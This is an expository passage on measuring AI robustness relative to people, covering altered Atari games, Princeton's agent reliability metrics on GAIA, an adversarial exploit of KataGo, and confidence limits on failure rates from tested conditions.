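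| Game and change | Original ratio | Changed ratio | DQN retention | Human retention | Relative retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 7.3 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turn red | 17 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| *Kangaroo*: dangers removed | 21 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5.3 | 0.0004 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move three pixels | 40 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
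| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 5.3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

DQN far outscored these players on all five original games but scored below them on four of the altered ones. On *Space Invaders* it lost about nine tenths of its score, but its original lead was so large that it still finished with twice the human score. On *Ms. Pac-Man* it kept only 10% of its score. The human retest matters here because people kept only 63% of theirs, so some of DQN's loss may be due to a harder maze.

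*Pong* also shows how a program can play well without being robust. The computer opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, so a program can aim by watching the opponent instead of the ball. That clue disappears when the opponent stops moving, though the ball is just as visible and the game should be easier. With this change, DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by an average of 15.

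The program with the higher ratio on the original *Pong* was less robust when the game was altered. DQN's ratio fell from 7.3 to 0.67, while IMPALA's fell from 5.5 to 3.2. IMPALA won the original game by an average of 9 points and still won the altered version by 6.

A variation can change how many points the game awards, so comparing raw scores across versions can mislead. On the altered version of *Asterix*, random play scores nine times as much as on the original, and people's average rose from 1,358 to 20,384. A program called PPO fell from 8,588 points to 5,594, about two thirds of its original score. After subtracting random play, PPO's retention is 0.42 and people's is 16, so its relative retention is below 0.03. If a variation multiplies everyone's points by the same factor, that factor cancels out of relative retention.

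*Boxing* again gives no usable figure, because people scored below random play on both versions. Their retention is 0.47, which looks like a decline, but the paper's own formula, which ignores the sign of the original score, gives a 53% improvement for the same results.

The study's design favours people in several ways. For the human comparison, the researchers chose variations on which most programs got worse and they expected people not to, so the 15 games show that large gaps exist but not how common they are. People also played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, and unlike the programs, they could learn from it as they played. With roughly eight people per game, the human averages are imprecise. On *Pong*, the 95% interval runs from −18 to −10 on the original and from −17 to −6 on the variation, so people may not have improved at all. But even if their true retention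 was 1, DQN's relative retention would be only 0.14.

Programs that receive a list of on-screen objects instead of the raw image did better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one type, SCoBots, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. All the programs in the study are small and specialised by current standards, so the study doesn't show how the same changes would affect a modern language model.

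IMPALA's average on a wider set of altered games stayed above expert human level, but the expert scores came from the original games. If experts also improve on the easier versions, IMPALA's true ratio on the altered set may not be above 1.

### Princeton's tests of AI agents

A research group at Princeton University has made similar measurements for agents built on language models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For robustness they run all the tasks once under normal conditions and then again with three kinds of change:

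- Faults, such as a tool that doesn't respond in time or returns an error.
- Changes in the environment that keep the meaning the same, such as a new date format or database fields in a different order.
- Rewordings of the instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

For each kind of change, the score is

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

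and the overall robustness score is the average of the three. This is retention with a cap at 1. The cap has a small cost, because chance can move a measured accuracy either way. If an agent's true retention is 1 but the measurements come out at 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the capped average is 0.975, so a perfectly stable agent looks slightly fragile. The cap would also hide an improvement like the ones people made on the simplified Atari games.

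Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* gives results for 12 agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching for information and using tools. Multiplying an agent's accuracy by its robustness gives a rough estimate of its accuracy after a change.

| Accuracy | Robustness | Approximate accuracy after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 37.8% | 0.98 | 37% |
| 74.7% | 0.95 | 71% |
| 34.7% | 0.72 | 25% |

Of the 12 agents, the one with 37.8% accuracy is the most robust and the one with 34.7% is the least. Dividing their accuracies by the same human score would give ratios only 9% apart, so the two agents would look nearly equal. But rewording the instructions lowers the first agent's accuracy to about 35% and the second's to about 21%. For 8 of the 12 agents, rewording lowered accuracy more than faults or environment changes did.

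The most accurate agent ranks only fourth on robustness, but after a change it still gets almost twice as many tasks right as the most robust agent. It is probably the better choice for work like GAIA's.

Accuracy and robustness are related, however, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 12 agents. The six most accurate agents are also the six most robust, with robustness scores of 0.92 or more, while none of the other six scores above 0.88. On this test, low accuracy would have been a useful warning of low robustness, but 12 agents on one set of tasks can't establish a general rule, especially if some share the same underlying technology.

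Rabanser and colleagues found a weaker connection over time. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. Part of the explanation is that reliability covers more than robustness. For consistency, they run the same task several times and calculate

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

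averaged over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1. An agent that has an even chance on every task scores 0. Both have 50% accuracy and therefore the same ratio to people, but a user can learn which tasks to give only the first.

The study didn't test people under the same changes, so it can't be used to calculate relative retention. People would probably cope well with a reworded request. A tool that stops responding might hinder a person as much as it does an agent, in which case a low fault score would partly reflect the difficulty of the job.

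### Average and worst-case performance

All these figures are averages, and an average gives little weight to rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, AI agents commonly have many harmless failures and a few disastrous ones.

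Rare failures matter even more when somebody can cause them on purpose. In Go, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player. Their program generally played poorly, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo by steering them into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Human players later learned the same trick.

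A superhuman player can have such a weakness because its average result weights its performance in each kind of position by how often that kind occurs. Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position that comes up in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary games. The weakness lowers its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which no normal test would detect. But an opponent who can bring about that position in every game reduces the program's win rate to zero.

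People have blind spots too, so a fair comparison would require searching for theirs as hard as for the AI's. This is difficult because people adapt. An attacker can play a fixed program millions of times without the program learning anything, but a person who loses twice to the same trick will usually start to look out for it. This ability to adapt is part of human robustness, and a test that gives each side one attempt doesn't measure it.

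Good performance under ordinary changes doesn't guarantee resistance to deliberate attacks. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) examined over 500 models and found that accuracy on familiar data, robustness to changed data and robustness to attack were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets. Some methods, such as using more training data or combining several models, improved several of these properties together. The study predates the current generation of models, but it is a reason to test robustness to attack separately wherever attackers are likely. Tamponi and colleagues note that a self-driving car needs protection from attacks, while a model that helps an epidemiologist forecast the spread of a virus may not.

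### How much evidence many conditions provide

A ratio measured across many different conditions is much better evidence of robustness than a ratio measured under one condition. If a test includes reworded requests, broken tools and unfamiliar tasks in roughly the proportions that users will meet them, the average ratio already reflects the losses they cause. A separate measure of retention then adds little for someone who cares only about average performance in use.

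The average can still hide a complete failure. A system with a ratio of 1.2 in nine conditions and 0 in the tenth has an average of 1.08. Testers who want evidence of robustness should therefore set a minimum in advance, such as a ratio of 1 or a retention of 0.9, and count the conditions in which the system falls below it. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the tolerable drop should be smaller for uses with higher risks, such as medical decisions.

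If a system would fail in a share f of all the conditions it might meet, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen conditions is (1 − f)ⁿ. When a test of n conditions finds no failures, setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on f of about 3/n.

| Conditions passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the share that would cause one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 15 | 18% |
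| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A good result in one condition rules out almost nothing, but good results in 300 conditions make frequent failures very unlikely. This limit on the failure rate holds only if the conditions are a random sample of those the system meets in use and the tester measures performance in each one accurately. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one condition than to 300. The table's limits also don't apply when an attacker chooses the conditions, because that choice isn't random.

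*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* similarly suggests that a program that learned only the original game but could handle enough of the paper's variations would probably have learned what the game is about. The paper also warns that developers may start to fit their programs to the published variations, which would make a good score weaker evidence.

Private tests avoid some of that problem. GPT-6.2's score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, covers 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and a perfect score requires completing all of them. If those games were a random sample of similar ones, the same calculation would put the share that the model can't complete with the same harness below about 5%. That is substantial evidence that it can handle unfamiliar games of this kind, but much weaker evidence about an office task with a vague goal and a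 broken tool, because none of the games includes either.
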